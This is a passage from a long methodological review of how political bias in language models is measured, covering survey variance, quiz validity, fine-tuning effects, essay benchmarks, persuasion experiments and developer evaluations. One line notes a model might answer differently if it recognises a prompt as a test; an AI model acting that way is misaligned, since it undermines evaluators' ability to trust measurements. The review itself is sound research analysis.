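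The models as a group also lean further left on some issues than on others. On healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, a large majority are to the left of the average strong Democrat. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most fall between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican. A total would therefore overstate how far left these models are on taxes and understate it on healthcare.

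Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that models look moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on different issues cancel out. Their issue scores are rather coarse evidence for this. The 2022 survey has four to eight questions per issue, and at least one issue in the 2024 survey seems to have only two. Nearly every model scores −1.51, −0.32, −0.22 or 0.98 on that issue, where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 the average strong Republican. Two yes/no questions would produce this pattern. Changing one answer moves a model by at least 1.2 points, more than the distance between the two partisan averages. With so few questions per issue, a model is almost certain to look extreme on at least one.

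### What the variance of the answers measures

To measure inconsistency, Aldahoul and colleagues coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, and calculated the variance of a respondent's 46 answers. The median voter's variance was 0.79, strong partisans averaged 0.61, and the models averaged 0.60. They conclude that models are about as consistent as strongly partisan voters. (Their introduction instead puts most models near the median voter, which these figures contradict.)

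But when every question has two options and the respondent answers all of them, this variance contains no information beyond the size of the average lean. A variance is the mean of the squared answers minus the square of the mean answer. Every answer is −1 or +1, so every squared answer is 1, and so is their mean. If m is the mean answer, then

variance = 1 − m².

On an eight-item scale, only five variances are possible for a model that leans left or is evenly split.

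| Left answers out of 8 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.75 | 0.44 |
| 6 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

The newspaper's chatbot gave six left answers, so its variance is 0.75. Any other respondent with six left answers has the same variance, regardless of which six they are.

A variance of 0.60 means that about 82 percent of the answers are on one side, and a variance of 0.79 means that about 73 percent are. Finding that models are more consistent than the median voter is therefore the same as finding that their answers lean further to one side.

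The same goes for a result about training. In three model families, the base versions had variances of 0.77 to 1.00 and the instruction-tuned versions 0.57 to 0.67. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that tuning both moves models to the left and makes their answers more coherent, but the lower variance is not separate evidence of coherence, because it follows from the leftward shift. For example, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave about 21 conservative answers out of 45 and the tuned version about 9 out of 46, and those counts alone produce the two variances, 1.00 and 0.63.

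Their alternative measure has the same weakness. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to the answers and took the inverse of the standard error of each respondent's estimated position. They intended higher values to show more inconsistency, and strong partisans scored about 4.5 while the median voter scored about 5.6. In that model, however, respondents who answer the same set of items and have the same estimated position also have the same standard error, even if some of them gave a much stranger combination of answers. The measure therefore shows how close a respondent is to the part of the scale where the items are most informative.

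When a model refuses items, the variance of its scores is no longer tied to its lean, but that doesn't make variance a good measure of consistency. If a refusal counts as zero, a model that refuses every item has a variance of zero and looks perfectly consistent.

### Questions that can identify a centrist

A two-option item records which position a model prefers but not how far it would go. A tester can measure that by offering a ladder of policies instead. For the minimum wage, the rungs might be 30 dollars an hour, 20 dollars, 12 dollars, the present level and no minimum at all, coded from −2 to +2. A model that picks the middle rung on all eight issues has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0. A model that picks −2 on four issues and +2 on the other four also has a mean of 0, but its variance is 4, so on a ladder the variance gives information that the mean does not.

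One of the researchers behind the 2022 *Moderates* article makes a similar point about people in *Conversation with Authors*, an interview published by the *American Political Science Review*. The researcher argues that many voters appear inconsistent partly because of the questions they are asked, and that questions with more finely graded answers would make it easier to identify the people in the middle.

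The middle option has to be an actual policy, because a model that chooses "neither" eight times has not shown a centrist view on any issue. A scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" doesn't solve the problem either. It measures how firmly a model agrees rather than how far-reaching a policy it supports, and a model can strongly agree with a very modest proposal.

Two-option items can give the same information if the tester asks several about each issue. A model might agree that the minimum wage should be at least 12 dollars but disagree that it should be at least 20 or at least 30. Those answers place its position somewhere from 12 dollars to just under 20. This method takes 24 items instead of eight, but it also exposes careless answers, since agreeing with "at least 30 dollars" while rejecting "at least 12" is a contradiction.

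Repeating the questions at a normal temperature helps less, though it does let a tester distinguish wavering from firm answers that offset each other. If all eight item means are near zero, the model wavers on every item. If four means are −1 and four are +1, its answers are firm but cancel out in the total. But a model that answers "deport all of them" half the time and "deport none of them" the other half doesn't hold a moderate view on deportation, even if its mean on that item is near zero.

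Free-text replies can show a compromise directly. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models political questions that American users had asked ChatGPT, and had three other models judge each reply as liberal, conservative or neutral. Of the original ChatGPT replies, 12.8 percent were liberal and 6.5 percent conservative, a net liberal lean of 6.3 points. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the figures were 20.4 and 13.4 percent, a net lean of about 7 points. The net leans are nearly equal, but 81 percent of ChatGPT's replies were neutral, compared with only 66 percent of Grok's, so more of Grok's liberal and conservative replies cancel each other out.

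This example is weaker than it looks. The judges often disagreed (the average kappa between pairs was 0.38), and roughly a third of Grok's "conservative" replies were to prompts for alternate histories about the Nazis, which have little to do with conservative politics today.

### Random answers that look moderate

On eight two-option items, a model that answers at random has a 27 percent chance of scoring exactly zero and about a 71 percent chance of scoring between −0.25 and +0.25. If every score in that range counts as balanced, a model that answers at random because it can't follow the questions would usually qualify.

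Base models seem the most likely to be answering at random, because developers haven't yet trained them to answer questions, and many of them score near the middle. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B had a variance of 1.00 on the survey questions, close to the average of 0.98 from tossing a coin for each of 46 questions. But the three base models that Aldahoul and colleagues kept gave mostly the same answers when the options changed places, and coin tosses wouldn't be that stable. Their near-even splits must have some cause other than pure chance, though it needn't be political.

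*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) checked quiz scores against three methods that don't use a quiz. Base models, chat models and two deliberately partisan models wrote thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. For the first method, Rozado compared how often two-word phrases appeared in these texts and in speeches by members of Congress, where Democrats favour phrases such as "gun violence" and Republicans phrases such as "balanced budget". For the second and third, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the policy recommendations leaned left or right, and how positive the texts were about 290 politicians, judges and journalists. All the models also took three political quizzes, ten times each.

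The chat models leaned left by all four methods. The base models scored close to the centre on the quizzes but leaned mildly left by each of the other three methods. Rozado suggests that base models often answer quiz questions incoherently, and that the noise hides whatever lean they have. If so, a quiz score near zero means different things for a base model and a chat model.

However, the evidence for a hidden lean in base models isn't strong. The three methods analyse texts from the same exercise, and two of them rely on the same judge, so their results aren't independent. Rozado also points out that the Democrats' phrases may simply be more common in everyday English. The phrase count does have some validation, as it correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of political slant across 48 news outlets.

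Base models don't always score near zero, either. Sakhawat and colleagues tested the base versions of two Llama 3 models, taking the permitted answer to which each model gave the highest probability. The models scored −0.6 and −0.5 on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, but −4.6 and −4.3 on the social axis, well into the libertarian half.

The two base models may have got these scores by favouring one answer. The reconstruction of the test's weights showed that a model that answers "strongly disagree" to everything gets much the same scores, because most of the social statements express authoritarian or traditional views. If the base models did favour one answer, their social scores are no more evidence of a political stance than their economic scores.

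Reversed statements, like those of Faulborn and colleagues, help detect models that answer at random or reject everything. When each statement is paired with its reverse, a model that answers at random agrees with exactly one statement in half the pairs on average, and has only a 3.5 percent chance of doing so in at least seven of eight pairs. A model that rejects everything never does so. A score near the middle is worth interpreting only if the model passes such a test.

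### Agreement between tests

Two tests should put models in roughly the same order if they measure the same trait, and in different orders if they measure different traits. Psychologists check both with a multitrait-multimethod analysis, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured with several tests.

Sakhawat and colleagues made such a table from the Political Compass Test and two other online quizzes, SapplyValues and 8Values. SapplyValues has an economic axis and splits the social side into authority and progressivism. 8Values has four axes, one of them economic. The published correlations suggest that the economic axes agree almost perfectly and that the social axis of the Political Compass Test measures something other than its name implies.

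| Axes compared | Published correlation | Correlation across 26 models |
|---|---|---|
| Political Compass economic and 8Values economic | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Political Compass economic and SapplyValues economic | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| Political Compass social and SapplyValues authority | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Political Compass social and SapplyValues progressivism | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The signs in the last row are adjusted so that a positive correlation means that libertarian and progressive scores go together.

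The table includes a second column of correlations because the published ones don't seem to come from the study's main set of 26 models. Their p-values are far too small for 26 data points but fit 70, the number in the smaller experiment with seven models and ten introductions. Ten runs of one model give little more evidence than one run about whether two tests rank models alike. For the full set, the economic correlations are calculated from the average scores that Sakhawat and colleagues list for each model, and the social ones come from their appendix.

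One model that both tests place far from the rest, such as Grok 4.1 Fast in the seven-model experiment, can produce a high correlation almost by itself. Grok 4 has a similar influence among the 26 models. Without it, the economic correlations fall from 0.71 to 0.60 and from 0.53 to 0.37. The economic axes thus consistently separate Grok from the other models, but they are much less consistent in how they order the others.

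The finding about the social axis still holds when the sample changes. The Political Compass Test labels this axis libertarian to authoritarian, but scores on it have almost no correlation with scores on the authority axis of SapplyValues. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most libertarian of the 26 models on the Political Compass Test, at −7.8. On SapplyValues it is slightly authoritarian, at +1.3, and the most progressive of the models. A headline calling Gemini libertarian would probably mislead readers who take the word to mean opposition to state power, because the axis mostly measures cultural progressivism.

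A test's axes should also be distinct. Across the 26 models, however, the economic and social scores on the Political Compass Test correlate at about 0.65, which is higher than the correlation between its economic axis and the economic axis of SapplyValues. This makes it harder to report the two scores as separate traits, but it mildly supports using a single left-right total, because models further to the left on economic questions also tend to be more progressive on social ones.

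The maker of a home-made scale can run the same check by giving two dozen models both the new items and a set of established survey questions. Measurement error limits the correlation. A scale with a reliability of 0.77 can't be expected to correlate above √0.77, or about 0.88, even with a perfect measure of the same trait, so a correlation of 0.7 would be a respectable result. With only one model, the tester can't calculate a correlation and has to rely on whatever evidence exists for similar items.

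### What fine-tuning does to the score

The simplest way to test whether a score responds to a change of stance is to train a model to take one side. Rozado included one model that developers had trained on left-wing text and another trained on right-wing text. Both scored on the intended side in the quizzes, and their policy recommendations and comments on public figures leaned the same way, although the right-wing model used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. A quiz that failed this test would be useless, but passing is easy because partisan training text covers much the same subjects as the quiz.

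A harder test for a score is whether it stays the same after a change that has nothing to do with politics. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, tested this on four small models from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma families. For each of four kinds of task (classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation), they fine-tuned every model once on politically neutral text and once on political text. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the Political Compass Test with ten prompts and several generation settings, for 2,693 completed tests in all.

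With four models and four tasks, each kind of text could change a score in 16 cases. The table shows how many of these changes were statistically significant.

| Training text | Social score changed | Economic score changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Political | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The neutral text changed the scores at least as often as the political text did. Kamal and colleagues found a similar result with the 8Values quiz. They point out that people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, and conclude that such tests may not be valid measures of a model's bias.

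The counts don't show how large the changes were. With dozens of completed tests for each retrained model, even a small shift can be statistically significant, so political text could still have caused larger shifts than neutral text. When Gemma was retrained on the classification task, for example, the neutral text had only a marginal effect on its social score, while the political text had a clear one. Political text also doesn't necessarily push a model towards either side.

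Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at answering the test's questions. Some retrained models could no longer answer certain questions, and the researchers discarded those tests. If neutral training made the remaining answers more erratic, the scores would move towards the score that random answers would give.

If a model's stance is the pattern of its answers, then a model that answers differently after neutral training has changed its expressed stance, and the test has measured that change correctly. But the change may not appear outside the test. Scoring policy recommendations from the same models before and after training, as Rozado did for other models, would show whether the training had changed their politics or only how they answer the test.

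Changing a model's stance on one issue can also change its stance on others. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies this in four Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters. The training set has about 6,000 political questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning set of answers. Training a model on the right-leaning answers about race, for example, also moved its stance on the economy.

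To look for the cause inside the models, they then trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version for each topic and compared the activity of individual neurons, the small units whose outputs a network combines. About 4 percent of the neurons, the general ones, differed strongly between the two versions on all six topics, and less than 1 percent, the topic-specific ones, did so only on particular topics. The researchers then copied the activity of these neurons from a right-trained model into the original model as it wrote its replies. Copying the activity of the general neurons moved the replies to the right on every topic, while copying that of the topic-specific neurons mainly affected the topic in question. When the researchers froze general neurons during training, the spread from one topic to others fell by 20 percent on average.

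This is some of the best evidence that a total can represent more than a list of separate answers, because it suggests that a common mechanism affects answers on different issues. But the general group of neurons is several times larger than the topic-specific one, so copying it could have a wider effect simply because it replaces more of the network. The neurons might also encode a conservative writer's style or persona rather than a political position. Even then, answers on different issues would tend to change together, and a total would reflect that.

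The hypothetical Model A at the start of this section, whose answers change on guns and nothing else, may therefore be hard to produce by ordinary fine-tuning. A tester with access to a model's weights can test this by training the model on one issue and measuring its answers on the other seven. If those answers move in the same direction, the total summarises something the issues share; otherwise, the tester would do better to report the eight answers separately.

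### Other explanations for a left-wing score

A score can be internally consistent, agree with other tests and change with training, and still have a cause other than a left-wing stance. One possible cause is that some items have an answer on which nearly all informed or decent people agree. The Political Compass Test includes the statement "Our race has many superior qualities, compared with other races", and rejecting it moves a chatbot's score towards the libertarian end.

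This explains part of the lean on some tests, but not the results from survey questions that divide the public. Aldahoul and colleagues found that many models are to the left of the average strong Democrat on government spending and healthcare, and that only a minority of American voters share the models' positions on these issues. Agreement among scientists might explain some of the lean on climate, but hardly the lean on spending. A tester can check a scale by removing the disputed items. Removing the carbon tax item moves Model A's score from −0.50 to −0.43, so that item isn't the main source of its lean.

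The models' answers may also reflect international opinion, while the scales score them by American standards. A model trained on text from around the world, and used around the world, might give answers on health insurance that are ordinary in Canada but considered left-wing in Texas.

The pattern across issues fits this explanation only in part. The lean is large on healthcare, as it predicts. But American gun laws also differ greatly from those of other rich countries, and on gun control most models are to the right of the average strong Democrat. The lean also appears outside the United States. Rozado earlier found similar results for policy recommendations about Britain and the European Union, and Barmettler's models sided mostly with the left on a Swiss questionnaire.

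Training text from around the world would presumably affect base models too, but in most comparisons they lean only mildly or not at all. This is only moderate evidence against the explanation, because base models' answers are so noisy. Developers could also introduce an international outlook later, through the people who write and rate the example answers.

A third explanation applies to famous quizzes. A model may have learned from online posts how people usually answer the exact statements in the Political Compass Test, and may repeat those answers without applying the same views elsewhere. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that answers shifted to the right after they translated the statements into German and back. This fits the explanation, though the translation may also have changed what some statements mean.

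Recognition can't fully explain the lean, because it also appears where there is no quiz. Rozado's chat models leaned left when they wrote policy recommendations. In the real conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues replayed, all five newer models gave more liberal than conservative replies, by margins of 7 to 24 percentage points. No model can have memorised answers to unpublished statements, so a home-made scale has an advantage over the famous quizzes until the tester posts its items online. Keeping a few items unpublished would preserve that advantage for the next round of models.

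## Whether the score predicts what the model does in use

People rarely ask a chatbot to agree or disagree with a statement. They ask it for an essay, an explanation or advice, and companies use models to sort news stories and customer messages. A reader who learns that Model A scores −0.50 on eight items will probably expect its essays to lean left as well. The chat models Rozado tested give that expectation some support, since they leaned left both in quizzes and in policy recommendations. It is much less certain that the size of a score carries over to other tasks, or that models keep the same order from left to right.

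### Questionnaire answers and ordinary replies

Questionnaires about values and personality have a similar problem. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), Song, Choi and colleagues gave eight open models two questionnaires about values, such as tradition and power, and two about personality. They compared the results with the models' behaviour on 104 questions and dilemmas from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column. Each came with five prewritten replies, and ratings from 681 people linked these replies to particular values and traits. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply, so a model that favoured replies linked to tradition got a high score for tradition.

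The two value questionnaires ranked a model's ten values similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between a questionnaire and the replies was only about 0.3. For personality, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other and at 0.26 and 0.11 with the replies. People's own questionnaire answers helped to predict which replies they identified with, so the replies weren't simply unrelated to the questionnaires.

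One likely cause is that the questionnaires make it obvious what they measure. When Song and colleagues reworded the items to hide this, the models answered items about the same value less consistently. Political items such as "Tighten gun control" are at least as obvious, since anyone can tell the topic and which side supports it. A user who asks for help with a letter to the local paper may give far fewer clues.

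But none of these questionnaires was political, and the study measured the probability of fixed replies rather than what the models would have written. The results are a reason for caution, but they don't show how far off a political score would be.

*Whose Side Are You On?* makes the comparison with political material. Its benchmark has 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries, either written in English or translated into English. For each post, a model answers five multiple-choice questions about whether it supports or opposes the stance in the post, writes a reply to the politician, and writes a comment to go with a repost. A second model then classifies the reply and the comment as support, opposition, neutral or unsure.

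*Whose Side Are You On?* compares multiple-choice answers, replies and comments from one fairly small model, Gemma 3 12B, on 2,000 posts. At least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed on 1,460 of the posts. On those, the multiple-choice stance matched the reply 59.8 percent of the time and the comment 55.4 percent of the time. The paper also reports 75.8 percent agreement between multiple choice and comments, which contradicts the 55.4 percent and is probably the agreement between replies and comments. If so, the reply and comment agreed with each other but not with the multiple-choice answer on 393 posts (27 percent).

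Some of this gap comes from classifier errors. Human reviewers checked 35 replies and 35 comments and found that the classifier had labeled 31 of the replies and 28 of the comments correctly. With a fifth of the comments misclassified, even a perfectly consistent model would show only about 80 percent agreement. Some of the disagreements were also mild. The researchers read 90 answers from 30 posts on which the formats disagreed, and 22 of those answers expressed a stance weakly or with qualifications. A model that picks "support" on a form and then writes a hedged comment has changed how strongly it supports the position more than which side it takes.

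Survey scores predict the direction of a model's lean more reliably than they predict how models rank against each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most conservative models on the survey questions that Aldahoul and colleagues used. But when they replayed real conversations, its liberal replies outnumbered its conservative ones by 14.8 percentage points, twice the margin for Grok 4.1 Fast. Both models leaned liberal in the conversations, as their survey answers would predict, but Claude leaned further than Grok even though its survey answers were more conservative.

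### Labelling the news

A model's politics could also affect tasks where nobody asks for its opinion. Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models the headlines and opening paragraphs of 1,063 news articles and had them rate each one on a seven-point scale from far left (−3) to far right (+3). On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points to the left of the labels from Ground News, a service that combines several organisations' ratings of news outlets. The models also recognised far-left articles much more accurately than far-right ones.

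The second result may follow from the first. If a model shifts every label slightly to the left, it still labels far-left articles correctly because the scale has no label further left, but it mislabels far-right articles as "right".

Sakhawat and colleagues then tested whether the models' scores on political quizzes predicted their errors, and found no statistically significant link. Economic scores on the Political Compass Test had almost no relation to errors on right-leaning articles (p = 0.86). The link closest to significance was between a model's progressivism and its extra error on far-right articles (p = 0.066, so chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 7 times in 100). Unexpectedly, the more progressive models treated far-left and far-right articles more evenly.

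However, the test could easily have missed a real link. With 26 models, a regression of this kind has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.5 or stronger. Nearly all the models were in the same quarter of the Political Compass, so their scores varied little, which makes a link harder to detect. The labels also add noise because they rate whole outlets, so an ordinary report about a storm counts as far right if a far-right site published it.

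A company that wants to sort news with Model A therefore can't conclude from its score of −0.50 that the labels will be biased, or from this study that they won't be. It would learn more by having people from both political sides label a few hundred articles and comparing the model's labels with theirs.

### Essays, poems and speeches

Writing is one of the most common uses of chatbots, and Röttger, Hinck and colleagues built *IssueBench*, the largest test of the political stances chatbots take when they write for users. They started from 1.77 million opening messages that people had sent to chatbots, and used keyword filters and GPT-4 to narrow these to about 32,100 English messages on political matters. After a program grouped similar messages, the researchers went through the groups and extracted 212 issues, from the legalisation of marijuana to the Yugoslav Wars.

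To make the requests, four graduate students took about 8,700 messages that asked for help with writing and replaced the issue in each with a blank. They removed words that favoured a side but kept spelling mistakes, such as "poeem" in one template. This produced 3,916 templates. Each of the 212 issues has a neutral version that only names it, a version that calls it good and a version that calls it bad. Combining the templates with every version of every issue gives 3,916 × 212 × 3 = 2,490,576 possible prompts, of which the researchers used 636,000.

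Llama 3.1 70B sorted the models' texts into six classes: only favourable, mostly favourable, neutral, mostly unfavourable, only unfavourable and refusal. It sometimes confused "only" with "mostly", but almost never labelled a favourable text as unfavourable.

Röttger and colleagues count a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of the texts it writes in response to the neutral version fall into one class. The ten models had a default on 156 to 180 of the 212 issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180, and 111 of those defaults were one-sided. A one-sided default isn't always a fault, since 25 of the issues are crimes or hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and fascism. Even if all 25 are among the 111, the model still had one-sided defaults on 86 others.

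The models' default stances also affected users who wanted a particular side. GPT-4o-mini reliably wrote in favour of 167 issues when the prompt called them good, and against 197 when the prompt called them bad. On issues where the models more often wrote only favourable texts by default, they less often wrote only unfavourable ones on request (a correlation of −0.58). Users who want to argue against a model's default therefore tend to get more hedged drafts than users who agree with it.

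For 20 issues, the researchers could compare the texts with votes by Democrats and Republicans on iSideWith, a website where people answer political questions. On a scale from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour), the models were on average 0.27 away from Democrats and 0.77 away from Republicans. They were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. On the death penalty, the models were more opposed than either party. They were at about −0.5, while Democrats were almost evenly split, at −0.04. The website's users chose to take part, and the 20 issues were those that both sources happened to cover. Still, the direction matches the results from the survey questions.

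The differences between models mostly disappeared in the texts they wrote, however. Röttger and colleagues measured how far apart two models' texts were on a scale from 0 (identical mix of stances) to 1, and no pair averaged more than 0.03. On the survey questions, a partly different group of models had ranged from the position of weak Democrats to well beyond that of strong Democrats. Two models that are several answers apart on a short scale could thus write very similar essays. The clearest exception was China's political system, which Qwen and DeepSeek, both Chinese models, most often wrote about favourably, while the others leaned negative. A scale of eight items on American politics would not have detected this difference.

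### How the requests are made

Realistic requests have wording problems too. The issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most reliably neutral included "the ethics of abortion", "the ethics of genetic engineering" and "the societal impact of AI", while those on which it was most favourable included "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions". An essay on the ethics of something almost has to weigh two sides, whereas one on reducing emissions starts from a goal and naturally covers how to achieve it. The wording may therefore account for part of the default stance. Similarly, the models in the Chalmers study tended to favour whatever proposal a prompt named.

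Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, tested how much it matters how the prompts are constructed. The study compares 2,700 prompts made from templates with 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing examples of real prompts. Both sets cover immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three wars. The users in them ask for help with writing, for information or for an opinion, and sound either neutral or committed to a side. Three models from other developers scored the replies from −2 (entirely on one side) to +2 (entirely on the other).

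The table shows how far GPT 5.4 mini leaned when the user was supposed to be neutral.

| Topic, and the side favoured | Request | Templates | Written by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, towards urgency | information | 1.63 | 0.39 |
| | opinion | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| | writing | 1.56 | 0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine, towards Ukraine | information | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| | opinion | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| | writing | 1.36 | 0.02 |
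| Immigration, towards more of it | information | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| | opinion | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | writing | 0.46 | 0.00 |

Across all six topics, replies to the neutral templates were on average 0.48 points from the middle, compared with 0.07 for replies to the prompts that Claude wrote. A tester who used the templates would report that the model strongly favours urgent climate action, while one who used Claude's prompts would report that it is nearly balanced.

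Chalkidis attributes most of the difference to the phrases inserted into the templates. The phrase for the war in Ukraine was meant to be neutral, but the model apparently responded to "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" as criticism of Russia. Climate change and Ukraine account for 85 percent of the total gap. On the other four topics, the two sets differed by only about 0.1 points on average, so templates can work well if the inserted phrase is neutral.

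The prompts that Claude wrote may have the opposite fault, inviting balanced answers more often than real users do. One is a request to describe a fair solution that both Israelis and Palestinians could accept, and almost any answer to that will sound balanced. Three human judges found these prompts about as realistic as real ones and more realistic than the templates, but that doesn't rule out the fault. There were too few real messages to settle which set was closer to the truth. The chat logs contained 247 on climate change, spread thinly over the kinds of request and the sides, and four on the conflict with Iran.

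Language models asked to judge realism marked the templates as unrealistic even more sharply than people did. A model that recognises a prompt as a test might answer it differently, although Chalkidis didn't test this. The problem is worse for forced-choice items, since hardly anyone but a tester sends them.

### Arguments between users and models

A score is based on unchallenged answers, but users argue with the model. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *PReSS*, gave 12 models 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test and let them answer freely. They then presented each statement again, once with an argument for it and once with an argument against it. They counted a stance as stable if the model kept it in both cases.

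| | Left-leaning models | Right-leaning models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable left answers | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| Unstable left answers | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Stable right answers | 10.5% | 44.7% |
| Unstable right answers | 17.1% | 21.1% |

Nearly half of the left-leaning models' left answers did not hold up under argument. (The right-leaning models were left-leaning ones that the researchers had retrained.) The more the meaning of a model's answers varied when a question was repeated, the less likely its stance was to hold. For the model whose changes were easiest to predict, this variation distinguished an unstable stance from a stable one 78 percent of the time. Model A's stance on the carbon tax, with 200 left answers out of 200, is therefore more likely to hold up under argument than its stance on immigration, with 120.

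But the test probably exaggerates how easily arguments persuade models. To make a counter-argument, Kabir and colleagues reversed the statement and added a rhetorical question supporting the reversed version. A model that agrees with whatever it reads would agree with both versions and count as persuaded. Giving it the reversed statement without an argument would separate this tendency to agree from persuasion. The models named in the study are also old and small, with 13 billion parameters at most, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

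Stable stances were also harder to change by training. When the researchers retrained three left-leaning models on right-wing answers, unstable left stances became stable right ones about 58 percent of the time, while stable left stances made that switch much less often. Two models with the same score could therefore respond differently to a developer's attempt to make them more balanced.

A model's influence on its users is the main reason people worry about its politics. Aldahoul and colleagues measured this influence in an experiment with 1,523 Americans. Each participant considered one policy proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before deciding whether to support a proposal, most participants discussed it with a language model for three minutes, while others decided without a discussion.

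The researchers picked the models by their scores on each topic. On gun control, for example, Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were at the conservative end and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were at the liberal end. In some conversations the model had instructions to argue for its side, while in others it only had to stay on the topic and otherwise behaved as usual.

On average, the conversations moved people 3.5 percentage points towards the model's side, entirely because some models were instructed to argue. Without those instructions, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. With them, the effect was 10.6 points larger. The average therefore depends on the mix of conversations, and the experiment deliberately included more without the instructions. If half the models had been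 instructed to argue, the average would have been about 5 points.

The ordinary conversations come closest to directly testing whether a model's topic score predicts its influence on users, and they showed no influence. The models may not have expressed their positions, or they may have expressed them without persuading anyone. Some models may also have been placed at the wrong end of the scale, since each topic score came from only a few questions. The conversations lasted only three minutes, so the result can't rule out an effect from months of use. But whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can evidently influence its users far more than the chatbot's score would suggest.

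### What the developers measure

The companies that make chatbots mostly measure how a model treats users rather than its political stances. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. A pair counts as even-handed if the two replies are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The test also measures how often a model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

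The even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views most often, but in only 46 percent of its replies. Anthropic has reported some assessment of political bias for each new model since February 2025, at first with a manual version of this test.

Since Anthropic's own model did the grading, the company also tried GPT-5 as a grader. The two models agreed on 92 percent of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models' results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

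The comparison between companies is weaker than the grading. Anthropic tested its own models with the system prompt from its app, which tells them to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. A study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business found that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers seem more neutral to users, who also trusted them more. Because prompts can have this effect, a model's score on a short scale given without the app's system prompt may not reflect how the app behaves.

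OpenAI published an evaluation a month before Anthropic's. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, a language model grades each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's political language, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed 30 percent less bias than earlier models. That figure compares OpenAI's models with each other on OpenAI's own index, so it doesn't show how much bias remains.

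One advantage of tests like these over a short issue scale is that they examine the kind of text that users receive. A paired test also needs neither a population baseline nor an agreed midpoint, and it can find faults that neutral questions miss. When GPT 5.4 mini got neutral requests for information about immigration from the set that Claude wrote, it leaned by only 0.02 points. The fault appeared only when Chalkidis compared users on opposite sides. The model's replies moved 0.78 points towards more immigration when the user seemed to favour it, but they didn't move towards less when the user seemed to favour that.

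The main objection remains that a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still always choose the same side when asked. GPT-5.5 came close to this in the re-run of the Washington Post's test, where it usually gave both sides' arguments but often showed some preference for the left. The developers' tests cover such choices in part. Giving personal opinions is one of the five faults OpenAI checks for, and some of Anthropic's prompts ask whether the model would support a policy. But if a tenth of the pairs asked for an opinion, a model could fail every one of them and still average 90 percent.

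The published even-handedness scores also don't show which political side a model favours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about 80 of the 1,350 pairs, and those failures could all have favoured the same side or been evenly split between the two.

How much a model's consistent choices matter depends on how often people make it choose. In a chat app, the model can set out the arguments and leave the decision to the user. But a foundation that has Model A pick one of two policy projects to fund gets a single answer. If the left-wing project usually wins, the foundation's funding will favor the left even if the model writes balanced essays. Forced-choice items resemble this task more closely than essays do. An even better test would be to give the model pairs of past applications of similar quality, in both orders, and count how often each side wins.
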